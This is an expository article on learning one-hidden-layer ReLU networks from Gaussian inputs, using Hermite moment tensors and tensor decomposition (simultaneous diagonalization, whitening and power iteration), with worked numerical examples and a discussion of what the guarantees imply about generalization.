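# Learning shallow networks with Gaussian inputs by tensor decomposition, and what the guarantees show about generalization

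## Learning a hidden network from Gaussian examples

In a neural network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. Such networks are among the simplest that pose the central difficulty of deep learning, finding many unknown weights from examples alone. One much-studied version of the problem assumes that an unknown network produces the labels and that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. Under those assumptions, certain averages of the data form arrays called tensors, and an algorithm can recover the hidden weights by splitting the tensors into simple pieces. Theorems of this kind guarantee low error on inputs the learner has never seen, which is called generalization, but how much they explain about generalization depends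 on their assumptions.

### The target network

An input x has d coordinates, each an independent draw from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1; in symbols, x ~ N(0, I). The label is y = f(x) + ξ, where ξ is noise that averages to zero at every input and f is the target network:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₖσ(wₖ·x).

The number of hidden units is k, wᵢ is the weight vector of unit i, and aᵢ is its output coefficient. The activation σ is usually the ReLU, σ(t) = max(t, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The learner knows the form of f and the distribution of the inputs, but none of the weights. It is given only pairs (x, y), from which it must produce a function h with error at most ε.

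Every wᵢ has length 1. With the ReLU, this doesn't restrict what the network can compute, because scaling the ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number. We can therefore divide a weight vector by its length and multiply the coefficient by that length. For example, a unit with weights (3, 4) and coefficient 2 computes the same function as one with weights (0.6, 0.8) and coefficient 10.

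The standard measure of error is the population risk, the average of (y − h(x))² over the distribution of inputs and labels. Zheng (2026), in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, splits this risk exactly into the variance of the noise plus the average of (f(x) − h(x))², where f is the target. The cross term vanishes because the noise averages to zero at each input. If the noise has variance 0.25 and h differs from f by 0.01 in mean square, the risk is 0.26, and no learner could bring it below 0.25. A guarantee about prediction therefore concerns the second part, the distance between h and f.

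Papers on this subject use different notation for the same model, and they use ε for different quantities. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) uses ε to bound the prediction error relative to the size of f. *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design* (Ge, Lee and Ma, 2017) uses it for a distance between weight matrices.

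| | Diakonikolas and colleagues | Zheng | Ge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of hidden units, k | k | k | m |
| Weight vector, wᵢ | wᵢ | uᵢ | bᵢ*, a row of B* |
| Output coefficient, aᵢ | βᵢ | aᵢ | aᵢ* |
| Limits on the coefficients | between 0 and 1 | non-negative, sum at most 1 | positive |
| Meaning of ε | relative root-mean-square prediction error | mean squared prediction error | distance from an optimal weight matrix |

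All three leave out biases, the constants that many networks add to w·x before applying the activation. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* (2021) includes them, with labels of the form aᵀσ(Wᵀx + b).

### Four questions about learning

Saying that a class of networks "can be learned" may mean that the examples contain enough information to determine f, that an algorithm can find f or something close to it in reasonable time, that the algorithm returns the target's weights, or that error on the training examples matches error on new inputs. Proving one of these does not prove the others.

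A learner with unlimited computing time would need relatively few examples. A target network with d = 100 and k = 10 has about a thousand weights. If each weight could take only ten values, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate networks. A learner that tried them all and kept the best fit would need a number of examples that grows with the natural logarithm of that count, which is about 2,300. Diakonikolas and colleagues treat it as well known that polynomially many examples suffice, meaning a number bounded by a fixed power of d, k and 1/ε.

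The running time of that search grows with the count itself, which makes it infeasible. Most of the research has gone into closing this gap. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, a 2020 algorithm for positive coefficients and arbitrary weight directions needed time poly(d/ε) + (k/ε)^O(k²). Later algorithms were still super-polynomial in k or in 1/ε, until the same group and Zheng reduced the time to a polynomial in d, k and 1/ε in October 2026. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) makes a related distinction between whether a simple predictor exists and whether a learning procedure has access to the statistics that identify it. A good h may exist, with plenty of data to confirm it, even though the averages that a given algorithm computes contain almost no information about it.

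In parameter recovery, the learner must return the network's weights and coefficients, not just predict its outputs. They can never be determined completely, because f stays the same if the hidden units are relabelled, or if a weight vector is multiplied by a positive constant and its coefficient is divided by that constant. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2021), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, call two networks equivalent when they differ only by such permutations and positive rescalings. They give a condition under which any network of the same architecture with zero population risk on noiseless labels must be equivalent to the target.

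The following example shows that some condition is necessary. Suppose w₁, w₂ and w₃ are unit vectors in the plane at 120 degrees to one another, so that w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0, and each has a coefficient of 1. Since σ(t) − σ(−t) = t for every t, the network with weights w₁, w₂, w₃ minus the network with weights −w₁, −w₂, −w₃ equals (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)·x, which is zero. The two networks therefore agree on every input, even though no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. A learner cannot determine from any amount of data which of them produced the labels, but either one gives the same predictions.

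Approximate knowledge of a network's function may not determine its weights, even when exact knowledge would. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a construction of networks whose outputs shrink uniformly to zero while any parameters that produce them grow without bound. An algorithm that aims only to predict can avoid this problem. The one by Diakonikolas and colleagues may represent several nearby weight vectors by a single direction, and it returns a linear function plus at most k absolute-value terms, which need not have the target's form. Recovering the weights is still useful for other purposes. Ge and colleagues mention applications that require the true parameters, and Bona-Pellissier and colleagues point out that a network's internal features are easier to interpret when its function determines its weights, but also that recovered weights help an attacker.

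Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, distinguish the expected risk, which averages the loss over the true distribution, from the empirical risk, which averages it over the training examples. The generalization gap is the difference between them. A lookup table that stores every training label and returns 0 elsewhere has zero training error, but a new Gaussian input never coincides with a stored one, so on new inputs the table does no better than the constant function 0. That function has almost no gap but is a useless predictor, so a small gap does not imply a small error. A prediction guarantee for a target network bounds the error on new inputs directly and need not bound the gap.

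### Tensors, singular values and the condition number

A tensor of order p is an array of numbers with p indices. A vector has order 1 and a matrix has order 2. An order-3 tensor in two dimensions is a 2 × 2 × 2 block of eight numbers. The simplest tensors are powers of a single vector. For v = (1, 2), the second power v⊗v is the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), whose (i, j) entry is vᵢvⱼ. The third power has entries vᵢvⱼvₗ, which range from 1·1·1 = 1 to 2·2·2 = 8. Any tensor formed by multiplying vectors in this way is called rank-one. In *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models*, Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues (2012) define the rank of a tensor as the smallest number of rank-one terms that add up to it. Tensor decomposition means finding those terms from their sum.

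The singular values of a matrix W measure how spread out its weight vectors are. Suppose the rows of W are two unit vectors w₁ and w₂, at an angle θ of at most 90 degrees. For a unit vector v, the product Wv has entries w₁·v and w₂·v. As v turns through all directions in the plane of w₁ and w₂, the length of Wv varies between the two singular values of W. The larger, √2·cos(θ/2), occurs when v points midway between the weight vectors. The smaller, √2·sin(θ/2), occurs when v is perpendicular to that midway direction.

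The condition number of a matrix is the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. For a matrix whose columns are two unit-length weight vectors at an angle θ of at most 90 degrees, it equals cot(θ/2). It is 1, the lowest possible value, when the vectors are perpendicular, 1.7 at 60 degrees, 11.4 at 10 degrees and about 115 at 1 degree. The condition number bounds how much a relative error can grow when someone solves a system of linear equations with that matrix. With weight vectors 10 degrees apart, an error of 1 percent in the estimated quantities can become an error of about 11 percent in the solution.

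A set of k weight vectors has k singular values, counting any zeros. If one vector is a linear combination of the others, the smallest singular value is zero and the condition number is infinite. This is true of the three vectors at 120 degrees, even though each pair is far apart, and of any set of more than d vectors in d dimensions.

### Why second moments are not enough

The learner can estimate averages of the label y times a function of the input x. The average of y alone gives only the sum of the coefficients, because σ(w·x) has the same mean, 1/√(2π), for every unit vector w. The average of y times x gives half the weighted sum of the weight vectors, which doesn't separate their individual directions. Averages of y times quadratic functions of x give, up to a known constant, the matrix M = Σ aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ, a sum of k rank-one terms, one for each hidden unit.

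Different sets of terms can add up to the same matrix M. Let w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), with both coefficients equal to 1. Each term is then a matrix with a single 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and M is the identity. If we rotate both vectors by an angle φ, they become (cos φ, sin φ) and (−sin φ, cos φ). The diagonal entries of the new sum are cos²φ + sin²φ = 1 and the off-diagonal entries cancel, so M is still the identity. Every perpendicular pair of unit vectors gives the same second moments, so a learner could not identify the right pair from second moments alone, even with unlimited data.

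Unequal coefficients help recover the weight vectors from the matrix only if the learner knows that the vectors are perpendicular. Anandkumar and colleagues note that an orthogonal decomposition of a matrix is unique when its eigenvalues, here the coefficients, all differ. Without perpendicularity, the matrix does not determine the vectors in two dimensions, because two directions and two coefficients make four unknowns and a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix has only three independent entries.

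Psychologists faced the same problem long before neural networks. *Algorithmic Aspects of Machine Learning* (Moitra, 2015) describes how Charles Spearman, who believed that test results depend on two aptitudes, mathematical and verbal, collected a thousand students' scores on ten tests in a matrix. At best, such a matrix determines the plane in which the two aptitudes lie. It can't identify the aptitudes themselves, because replacing them with two mixtures of them and adjusting the demands of each test to match would give the same scores.

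We can remove the ambiguity by using the sum T of the fourth tensor powers of w₁ and w₂. The entry of T at position (1, 1, 2, 2) is 0 for the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1), but 1/2 for the pair turned by 45 degrees. Contracting T with a unit vector v in all four positions gives (w₁·v)⁴ + (w₂·v)⁴. If v makes an angle α with w₁, this equals cos⁴α + sin⁴α, which is 1 when v lies along one of the weight vectors and falls to 1/2 midway between them. We can therefore find the weight vectors by searching for the peaks of this expression. The same search fails on the matrix because the corresponding expression, cos²α + sin²α, is 1 in every direction.

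Anandkumar and colleagues prove the general fact for order 3: if a tensor has an orthogonal decomposition, that decomposition is unique, even when coefficients coincide. *Discovery of Latent Factors in High-dimensional Data Using Tensor Methods* (2016) states the version for order 4, where the decomposition is unique up to rearranging the vectors and flipping their signs. The signs are lost because w and −w have the same fourth power. An order-3 tensor would keep the signs, but the ReLU's third-order moment tensor vanishes because σ(t) = t/2 + |t|/2 is a straight line plus an even function. High order alone does not guarantee success. Anandkumar and colleagues warn that a general tensor may have several decompositions and that finding one is usually intractable. The example was easy because its weight vectors were perpendicular.

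### Why the inputs are Gaussian

Some assumption about the inputs is hard to avoid. Zhao describes a result of Klivans and Sherstov in which the inputs are encrypted messages and the labels are their decryptions. An efficient learner for a certain class of two-layer threshold networks would break the encryption, whatever form its predictor took. These inputs don't resemble natural data, but if the encryption is secure, no efficient method can learn this class under every input distribution.

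The Gaussian is the most convenient input distribution because it looks the same from every direction. For any unit vector w, the number w·x follows the standard normal distribution, and for two unit vectors the joint distribution of w₁·x and w₂·x depends only on the angle between them. Averages over the inputs therefore depend only on the geometry of the weight vectors. If the coordinates of x are instead independent coin flips, +1 or −1, the distribution of w·x changes with the direction of w. For example, w·x has two possible values when w = (1, 0) and four when w = (0.6, 0.8). The Hermite polynomials are orthogonal under the Gaussian, which lets a learner isolate one tensor order at a time.

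The coordinates of x need not be independent with variance 1, as long as x is Gaussian with mean zero and a known, invertible covariance matrix Σ. Ge and colleagues point out that the learner can then replace x by x′ = Σ^(−1/2)x, which has covariance I, and treat Σ^(1/2)wᵢ as the new weight vector. Their inner product is still wᵢ·x, so the labels do not change. This step is called whitening.

Whitening changes the angles between the weight vectors. Suppose the first input coordinate has standard deviation 3 and the second has standard deviation 1, and take the perpendicular weight vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. After whitening, they point along (3, 1) and (3, −1), about 37 degrees apart, and once their lengths are absorbed into the coefficients, the condition number has risen from 1 to 3. Any theorem's assumption that the weights are well spread applies to these new vectors, so it is partly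 a condition on the data. If the inputs have a nonzero mean, subtracting it leaves a constant inside each hidden unit, and the model then needs biases. Whitening corrects only the covariance, so inputs that are skewed, discrete or clustered remain non-Gaussian.

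## How moments of the labels reveal the hidden weights

A learner has only inputs and labels, so it must construct the sum of the weight vectors' fourth tensor powers from averages. Gaussian inputs make an exact construction possible. If the learner multiplies each label by a suitable Hermite polynomial of degree p in the input and averages the products, every part of the network except its order-p tensor cancels.

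### Hermite polynomials in two directions

The normalized Hermite polynomials begin

h₀(t) = 1, h₁(t) = t, h₂(t) = (t² − 1)/√2, h₃(t) = (t³ − 3t)/√6, h₄(t) = (t⁴ − 6t² + 3)/√24.

Let E stand for an average over the random inputs, and let g be a standard normal number. Then E[hₚ(g)h_q(g)] is 1 when p = q and 0 otherwise, so the polynomials behave like perpendicular axes of length 1. Any activation with a finite mean square has an expansion along these axes:

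σ(t) = σ̂₀h₀(t) + σ̂₁h₁(t) + σ̂₂h₂(t) + …, where σ̂ₚ = E[σ(g)hₚ(g)].

The number σ̂ₚ is the Hermite coefficient of degree p.

Each hidden unit applies the activation to a different projection wᵢ·x, so the learner also needs to know what happens when the two polynomials have different arguments. For unit vectors u and v with inner product ⟨u,v⟩,

E[hₚ(u·x)h_q(v·x)] = ⟨u,v⟩ᵖ when p = q, and 0 when p ≠ q.

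Ge and colleagues base their calculations on the fact that, for unit vectors u and v and a standard Gaussian input x, the average of hₚ(u·x)h_q(v·x) is ⟨u,v⟩ᵖ if p = q and zero otherwise. Here hₚ is the normalized Hermite polynomial of degree p. The proof uses the identity exp(st − s²/2) = Σₚ sᵖhₚ(t)/√p!. We set t = u·x, multiply by the same exponential with t = v·x and r in place of s, and average the product. Since s(u·x) + r(v·x) is Gaussian with mean zero and variance s² + r² + 2sr⟨u,v⟩, the average of its exponential is the exponential of half that variance. The terms s²/2 and r²/2 cancel, which leaves exp(sr⟨u,v⟩). Its power series contains s and r only in equal powers, so the average of hₚ(u·x)h_q(v·x) is zero unless p = q. Matching the coefficients of sᵖrᵖ gives ⟨u,v⟩ᵖ as the average when p = q.

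### The moment identity

The label is y = Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x) + ξ. Multiply it by hₚ(v·x) for some unit vector v that the learner chooses, and average. The noise averages out. In each hidden unit, replace σ by its Hermite expansion. Only the degree-p term survives, with the factor ⟨wᵢ,v⟩ᵖ, and therefore

E[y hₚ(v·x)] = σ̂ₚ Σ aᵢ⟨wᵢ,v⟩ᵖ.

The learner can estimate the left side from examples, and the right side depends only on the hidden weights and coefficients. Dividing both sides by the known number σ̂ₚ leaves Σ aᵢ⟨wᵢ,v⟩ᵖ on the right. This sum is the tensor Tₚ = Σ aᵢwᵢ^⊗p contracted with v in all p positions, where wᵢ^⊗p is the pth tensor power of wᵢ.

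The Hermite tensor Heₚ(x) does the same for all directions v at once. At order 1 it is x, and at order 2 it is the matrix xxᵀ − I. At any order, contracting it with a unit vector v in all positions gives √p!·hₚ(v·x). The contractions with all possible v determine a symmetric tensor completely, so the identity also holds between tensors:

E[y Heₚ(x)] = √p!·σ̂ₚ Tₚ.

The left side is the Hermite moment of order p. It depends on the weights only if σ̂ₚ is nonzero, so the activation determines which orders a learner can use.

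### Which orders the ReLU leaves

For the ReLU, σ̂₀ = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and σ̂₁ = 1/2. Every odd coefficient from degree 3 on is zero, since the ReLU is a straight line plus an even function. For even p from 2 on, Zheng gives the general formula

σ̂ₚ = (−1)^(p/2 − 1) · (p − 3)!! / √(2π·p!).

The double factorial (p − 3)!! is the product of the odd numbers from p − 3 down to 1, and is defined as 1 when p = 2. This gives σ̂₂ ≈ 0.282, σ̂₄ ≈ −0.081 and σ̂₆ ≈ 0.045. We can check the value at degree 4 by hand. The averages of σ(g), σ(g)g² and σ(g)g⁴ are 1/√(2π), 2/√(2π) and 8/√(2π), so the average of σ(g)(g⁴ − 6g² + 3) is (8 − 12 + 3)/√(2π) = −1/√(2π). Dividing by √24 gives σ̂₄ ≈ −0.081.

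A footnote in the paper by Ge and colleagues gives a different formula, which squares the double factorial and omits the alternating sign. It can't be right, because the squares of the coefficients must add up to E[σ(g)²] = 1/2, and the footnote's coefficient at degree 10 would be about 2.3. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* gives the same signed values as Zheng. The error has little effect on the method of Ge and colleagues, which uses only degrees 2 and 4, where the double factorial is 1, and multiplies by the sign of σ̂₄. But a programmer who took σ̂₄ to be positive would get the fourth-order tensor with its sign reversed.

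*Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* gives the contribution of a unit with a bias, aσ(w·x + b), to the Hermite moment of order p ≥ 2 as (−1)ᵖ a He_{p−2}(b) exp(−b²/2)/√(2π) times w^⊗p, where He_{p−2} is the one-variable Hermite polynomial without the normalizing factor. Since He₂(b) = b² − 1, a unit with bias 1 or −1 disappears from the fourth-order moment. The paper's algorithm therefore decomposes moments of two consecutive orders, because consecutive Hermite polynomials never vanish at the same point. Orders 3 and 4 are enough when the weight vectors are linearly independent. The ratio of a unit's third-order coefficient to its second-order coefficient is −b. A large bias is harder to handle because the factor exp(−b²/2) becomes very small. At b = 4 it is about 0.0003, and the unit is practically a linear function that contributes almost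 nothing at orders above 1.

### The squared loss as a sum of tensor losses

Training usually minimizes squared error instead of computing Hermite moments, but on Gaussian inputs the same tensors appear in the squared error. Suppose the candidate is another network, h(x) = Σ cⱼσ(vⱼ·x), with unit vectors vⱼ and any number of units. Squaring f(x) − h(x) produces products of pairs of hidden units, and each pair has a known average. For example, E[σ(wᵢ·x)σ(vⱼ·x)] is the sum over p of σ̂ₚ²⟨wᵢ,vⱼ⟩ᵖ. Now collect all the terms with the same p. They are

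σ̂ₚ² times (Σ aᵢaⱼ⟨wᵢ,wⱼ⟩ᵖ − 2 Σ aᵢcⱼ⟨wᵢ,vⱼ⟩ᵖ + Σ cᵢcⱼ⟨vᵢ,vⱼ⟩ᵖ),

where each sum runs over all pairs i, j. The inner product of two tensor powers, taken entry by entry, is ⟨w,v⟩ᵖ, so the bracket is the squared distance between two tensors. This gives the formula of Ge and colleagues:

E[(f(x) − h(x))²] = Σₚ σ̂ₚ² ‖Σ aᵢwᵢ^⊗p − Σ cⱼvⱼ^⊗p‖².

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The population risk is this quantity plus the variance of the noise. Each summand is the loss of a tensor-decomposition problem, in which the candidate's units approximate Tₚ by a sum of k rank-one terms. Minimizing squared error therefore means solving these problems for all p at once, with the same weight vectors.

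For the ReLU, the factors σ̂ₚ² are 0.159, 0.25 and 0.080 at orders 0, 1 and 2, but only 0.0066 at order 4 and 0.0020 at order 6. Most of their sum therefore comes from orders that cannot separate the hidden units. For example, the network |x₁| + |x₂| consists of four ReLUs with coefficients 1 and weights (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Rotating it by 45 degrees leaves its tensors at orders 0 to 3 unchanged. The outputs of the original and rotated networks differ by 0.117 in mean square, of which order 4 contributes 0.053 and order 6 contributes 0.024. Each output has a variance of 0.727, so a learner could have every direction wrong by 45 degrees, the largest error possible for this network, and still account for 84 percent of the variance.

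Ge and colleagues extend the formula to a candidate whose activation differs from the target's. If the candidate uses σ̂₂h₂ + σ̂₄h₄ in place of the ReLU, only the losses of orders 2 and 4 depend on its weights. They built on this observation to design an objective whose local minima all correspond to the true weights.

### Splitting the tensor by simultaneous diagonalization

Once the learner has an estimate of T₄, it must split it into its rank-one terms. One method turns the task into an eigenvector problem. Contract T₄ twice with a vector u, which leaves the matrix

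M_u = Σ aᵢ⟨wᵢ,u⟩²wᵢwᵢᵀ.

On its own this matrix is as ambiguous as the second-order moment. A second contraction with a different vector v produces a matrix M_v with the same hidden directions but different multipliers. Let W be the matrix whose columns are the weight vectors, and suppose for now that k = d. Then M_u = W D_u Wᵀ and M_v = W D_v Wᵀ, where D_u and D_v are diagonal matrices with entries aᵢ⟨wᵢ,u⟩² and aᵢ⟨wᵢ,v⟩². In the product M_u M_v⁻¹ the factors Wᵀ cancel:

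M_u M_v⁻¹ = W (D_u D_v⁻¹) W⁻¹.

The columns of W are therefore eigenvectors of this matrix, and the eigenvalue of wᵢ is ⟨wᵢ,u⟩²/⟨wᵢ,v⟩². The eigenvalues do not depend on the output coefficients, so the coefficients may be positive or negative as long as none is zero.

The argument requires the weight vectors to be linearly independent, because otherwise W has no inverse. The eigenvalues must also be distinct, because a repeated eigenvalue has a plane of eigenvectors. If u and v were equal, the product would be the identity matrix and every vector would be an eigenvector. Choosing u and v at random makes the eigenvalues distinct with probability 1, provided no two weight vectors are parallel. When there are fewer units than dimensions, the learner uses a pseudoinverse, which inverts M_v only on the space the weights span, and keeps the k eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues.

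For example, let w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart, with both coefficients equal to 1. Take u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1)/√2. The squared inner products of w₁ and w₂ with u are 1 and 0.36, and those with v are 0.5 and 0.98. The matrix w₁w₁ᵀ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and w₂w₂ᵀ has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), so the results are as follows.

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
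|---|---|---|
| M_u | 1.1296, 0.1728 | 0.1728, 0.2304 |
| M_v | 0.8528, 0.4704 | 0.4704, 0.6272 |
| M_v⁻¹ | 2.00, −1.50 | −1.50, 2.72 |
| M_u M_v⁻¹ | 2.00, −1.22 | 0, 0.367 |

Multiplying the last matrix by (1, 0) gives (2, 0), so w₁ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2 = 1/0.5. Multiplying it by (0.6, 0.8) gives (0.220, 0.294), so (0.6, 0.8) is also an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 0.367 = 0.36/0.98. The eigenvectors are therefore the two hidden directions. Neither M_u nor M_v alone is enough to find them. The leading eigenvector of M_u, for example, points about 10 degrees away from w₁.

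The coefficients follow from linear equations. The bottom-right entry of M_u is 0.2304, and only w₂ contributes to it, adding 0.36 × 0.64 × a₂, so a₂ = 1. The top-left entry then gives a₁ = 1. The sign of each vector is still unknown, because an even-order tensor does not determine it. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* determines the signs from the first moment. In the example, E[yx] = (w₁ + w₂)/2 = (0.8, 0.4). If the eigenvector routine returned (−0.6, −0.8) as its second vector, writing (0.8, 0.4) as a combination of the two recovered vectors would require a negative multiplier on the second, so the learner would flip that vector.

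With a finite sample, the learner has only estimates of the two matrices. *Efficient Tensor Decomposition* (Vijayaraghavan, 2020) shows that the rank-one terms can still be recovered to a chosen accuracy if the error in every tensor entry is smaller than that accuracy by a factor polynomial in the dimension and the condition number of the weights. Nearly parallel weights therefore require more precise estimates. Because M_u M_v⁻¹ is not symmetric, a small change in its entries can greatly change its eigenvectors, and noise could even leave it with too few of them. The proof uses gaps between the eigenvalues to rule out both problems, which is another reason for choosing u and v at random.

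Many papers call the method Jennrich's algorithm, and Vijayaraghavan traces it to a 1970 paper by Harshman, who credited Jennrich. *An efficient uniqueness theorem for overcomplete tensor decomposition* (2024) disputes the name, arguing that the algorithm Harshman attributed to Jennrich doesn't use simultaneous diagonalization.

Networks with more units than input dimensions need tensors of higher order. The three vectors at 120 degrees in the plane are linearly dependent, so the method fails on their fourth-order tensor. But their squares wᵢ⊗wᵢ are linearly independent, so a learner can group the indices of the sixth-order tensor in pairs and treat it as a third-order tensor built from those squares. The same eigenvector calculation then finds the three directions, but not their signs, which cannot be determined from any amount of data.

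### Whitening and tensor power iteration

The other standard method first makes the hidden directions perpendicular and then finds them one at a time. It requires positive output coefficients. Anandkumar and colleagues describe it for third-order tensors, and the same steps work for fourth-order tensors.

The first step uses the second-order tensor M = Σ aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ to compute a matrix R for which RᵀMR is the identity. The learner builds R by dividing each eigenvector of M that has a nonzero eigenvalue by the square root of that eigenvalue. The vectors √aᵢ·Rᵀwᵢ then have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, because their k outer products sum to the k × k identity. This step is also called whitening, but it makes the transformed weight vectors perpendicular, whereas whitening the inputs removes their correlations.

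In the example, M has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Its eigenvalues are 1.6, in the direction midway between w₁ and w₂, and 0.4, in the perpendicular direction. Whitening divides lengths along the midway direction by √1.6, which shrinks them, and lengths along the perpendicular direction by √0.4, which stretches them. In the new coordinates, the weight vectors become (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707), which are 90 degrees apart.

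Applying Rᵀ to every index of T₄ gives a tensor whose rank-one terms are fourth powers of these perpendicular vectors, with multipliers 1/aᵢ. Power iteration starts from a random unit vector, contracts the tensor with it in three positions, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. If the current vector has component cᵢ along the ith hidden direction, the next one has a component proportional to cᵢ³/aᵢ. Cubing widens the ratio between larger and smaller components. For example, with two hidden directions and equal aᵢ, components that start in the ratio 2 to 1 reach 8 to 1 after one step and 512 to 1 after two, which puts the vector about a tenth of a degree from a hidden direction. The learner then undoes the whitening to recover the original weight vector, subtracts the term it has found, and starts again.

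The same iteration on a matrix would make no progress, since whitening has turned the matrix into the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged. The tensor iteration also has unwanted fixed points. The direction midway between two hidden directions is fixed when their coefficients are equal, but any deviation from it grows. Anandkumar and colleagues prove that the set of starting points from which the iteration fails to reach a true component has measure zero, so a random start avoids them with probability 1.

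### What higher orders cost

A higher-order tensor can separate the hidden directions more sharply. Diakonikolas and colleagues contract a tensor of order 2p + 2 with a vector u in all but two positions, which leaves Σ aᵢ|⟨wᵢ,u⟩|²ᵖwᵢwᵢᵀ. If u is closer to one weight vector than to the others, that vector's term dominates the sum when p is large, and the matrix is almost rank one. In the example with u = (1, 0), raising the order from 4 to 12 reduces the second unit's multiplier from 0.36 to 0.006 and brings the leading eigenvector from 10 degrees away from w₁ to within 0.2 degrees.

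The price is steep, as the following figures for the ReLU and 100-dimensional inputs show.

| Order p | Coefficient σ̂ₚ | Tensor entries, d = 100 | Mean fourth power of hₚ(g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.282 | 10⁴ | 15 |
| 4 | −0.081 | 10⁸ | 639 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 10¹² | about 35,000 |
| 8 | −0.030 | 10¹⁶ | about 2.2 million |

The shrinking coefficients are the mildest of these problems. A learner must divide its estimated moment by σ̂ₚ, which magnifies sampling error, but the coefficients shrink only about as fast as p^(−5/4). The division alone multiplies the variance of the estimate by 12 from order 2 to order 4, and by about another 7 from order 4 to order 8.

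Heavy tails are a worse problem. Every hₚ(g) has a mean square of 1, but at high degrees a few extreme inputs account for most of it. The mean fourth power measures this concentration, and for a standard normal number it is only 3. When rare inputs dominate an average, a sample that misses them gives a misleading estimate. Zheng reduces this error by clipping extreme multipliers and taking the median of averages from several batches, but the number of examples in that analysis still grows exponentially with the order.

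The number of entries affects both storage and the number of examples needed. When d = 100, symmetry leaves only about 4.4 million of the 100 million entries at order 4 distinct, but each has its own sampling error. The squared norm of He₄(x) for a single input averages d(d + 1)(d + 2)(d + 3), or about 106 million, whereas the fourth tensor power of a unit weight vector has norm 1. Averaging over n examples divides the squared error by n, so estimating the whole tensor accurately in this norm would take more than 100 million examples. Vijayaraghavan gives the general rate as d^O(p) examples for a moment of order p, which is polynomial in d only if p is fixed.

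A learner can at least avoid storing the tensor. Simultaneous diagonalization uses only the contractions M_u and M_v, and for the ReLU the learner can estimate M_u directly as −√(2π) times the average of

y·[(t² − 1)(xxᵀ − I) − 2t(uxᵀ + xuᵀ) + 2uuᵀ], with t = u·x and u a unit vector.

At d = 100, this matrix has 10,000 entries instead of the tensor's 100 million.

### Known inputs that are not Gaussian

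The Hermite moments can also be interpreted as average derivatives, and this interpretation carries over to other input distributions. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) uses a version of Stein's lemma, by which E[f(x) Heₚ(x)] for Gaussian inputs equals the average of the pth derivative of f, a tensor of order p. By the chain rule, each derivative of aᵢσ(wᵢ·x) adds a factor of wᵢ, so the pth derivative of the network is Σ aᵢσ⁽ᵖ⁾(wᵢ·x)wᵢ^⊗p. Averaging over x turns each σ⁽ᵖ⁾(wᵢ·x) into a number and leaves a sum of tensor powers of the weights.

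Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar (2014), in *Score Function Features for Discriminative Learning*, showed how to do this for any sufficiently smooth input density p(x). They define the score function of order m as

S_m(x) = (−1)ᵐ ∇ᵐp(x)/p(x),

where ∇ᵐ is the mth derivative, and prove that E[y S_m(x)] is the average mth derivative of the label function. The proof is integration by parts. In one dimension with m = 1, the average of f(x)S₁(x) is the integral of −f(x)p′(x), and moving the derivative from p to f turns it into the integral of f′(x)p(x). For Gaussian inputs the score functions are the Hermite tensors. For the logistic distribution, which has a similar bell shape but heavier tails, S₁(x) is tanh(x/2) in place of x, and S₂(x) is (3 tanh²(x/2) − 1)/2 in place of x² − 1. These functions stay bounded, so extreme inputs do less damage to the averages.

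The multipliers are less convenient than in the Gaussian case because they may vary with the direction of wᵢ. For a ReLU, the second derivative is a spike at zero, so the average second derivative of σ(wᵢ·x) is the probability density of wᵢ·x at zero, and the average fourth derivative is the curvature of that density at zero. Under a Gaussian, these are 0.399 and −0.399 for every unit. Under another distribution, a unit whose density has no curvature at zero would be missing from the fourth-order tensor. Two consecutive average derivatives can both be zero, although Janzamin and colleagues argue otherwise. For example, if the activation is h₆ and the inputs are Gaussian, the average derivatives of orders 1 to 5 are all zero.

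*Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity* (Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar, 2015) later turned the identity into a complete training algorithm. The algorithm averages the label times S₃(x), whitens the resulting tensor, finds the weight vectors by power iteration, estimates the biases with a Fourier method, and fits the output coefficients by regression. The guarantee covers sigmoid-like activations whose average third derivative is not zero. It excludes a ReLU network without biases on Gaussian inputs because the third-order moment of such a network is zero. For Gaussian inputs and well-spread weights, the number of examples required grows roughly as kd³/ε², where ε is the error.

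The method assumes that the learner knows the input density, at least up to a constant factor, which cancels in the ratio ∇ᵐp/p. Janzamin and colleagues point out that this is realistic when an experimenter chooses the inputs, as in a poll or a drug trial. The density must also be smooth. Inputs of zeros and ones have no density to differentiate, and the problem then includes learning parities from noisy labels, which Janzamin and colleagues cite as hard.

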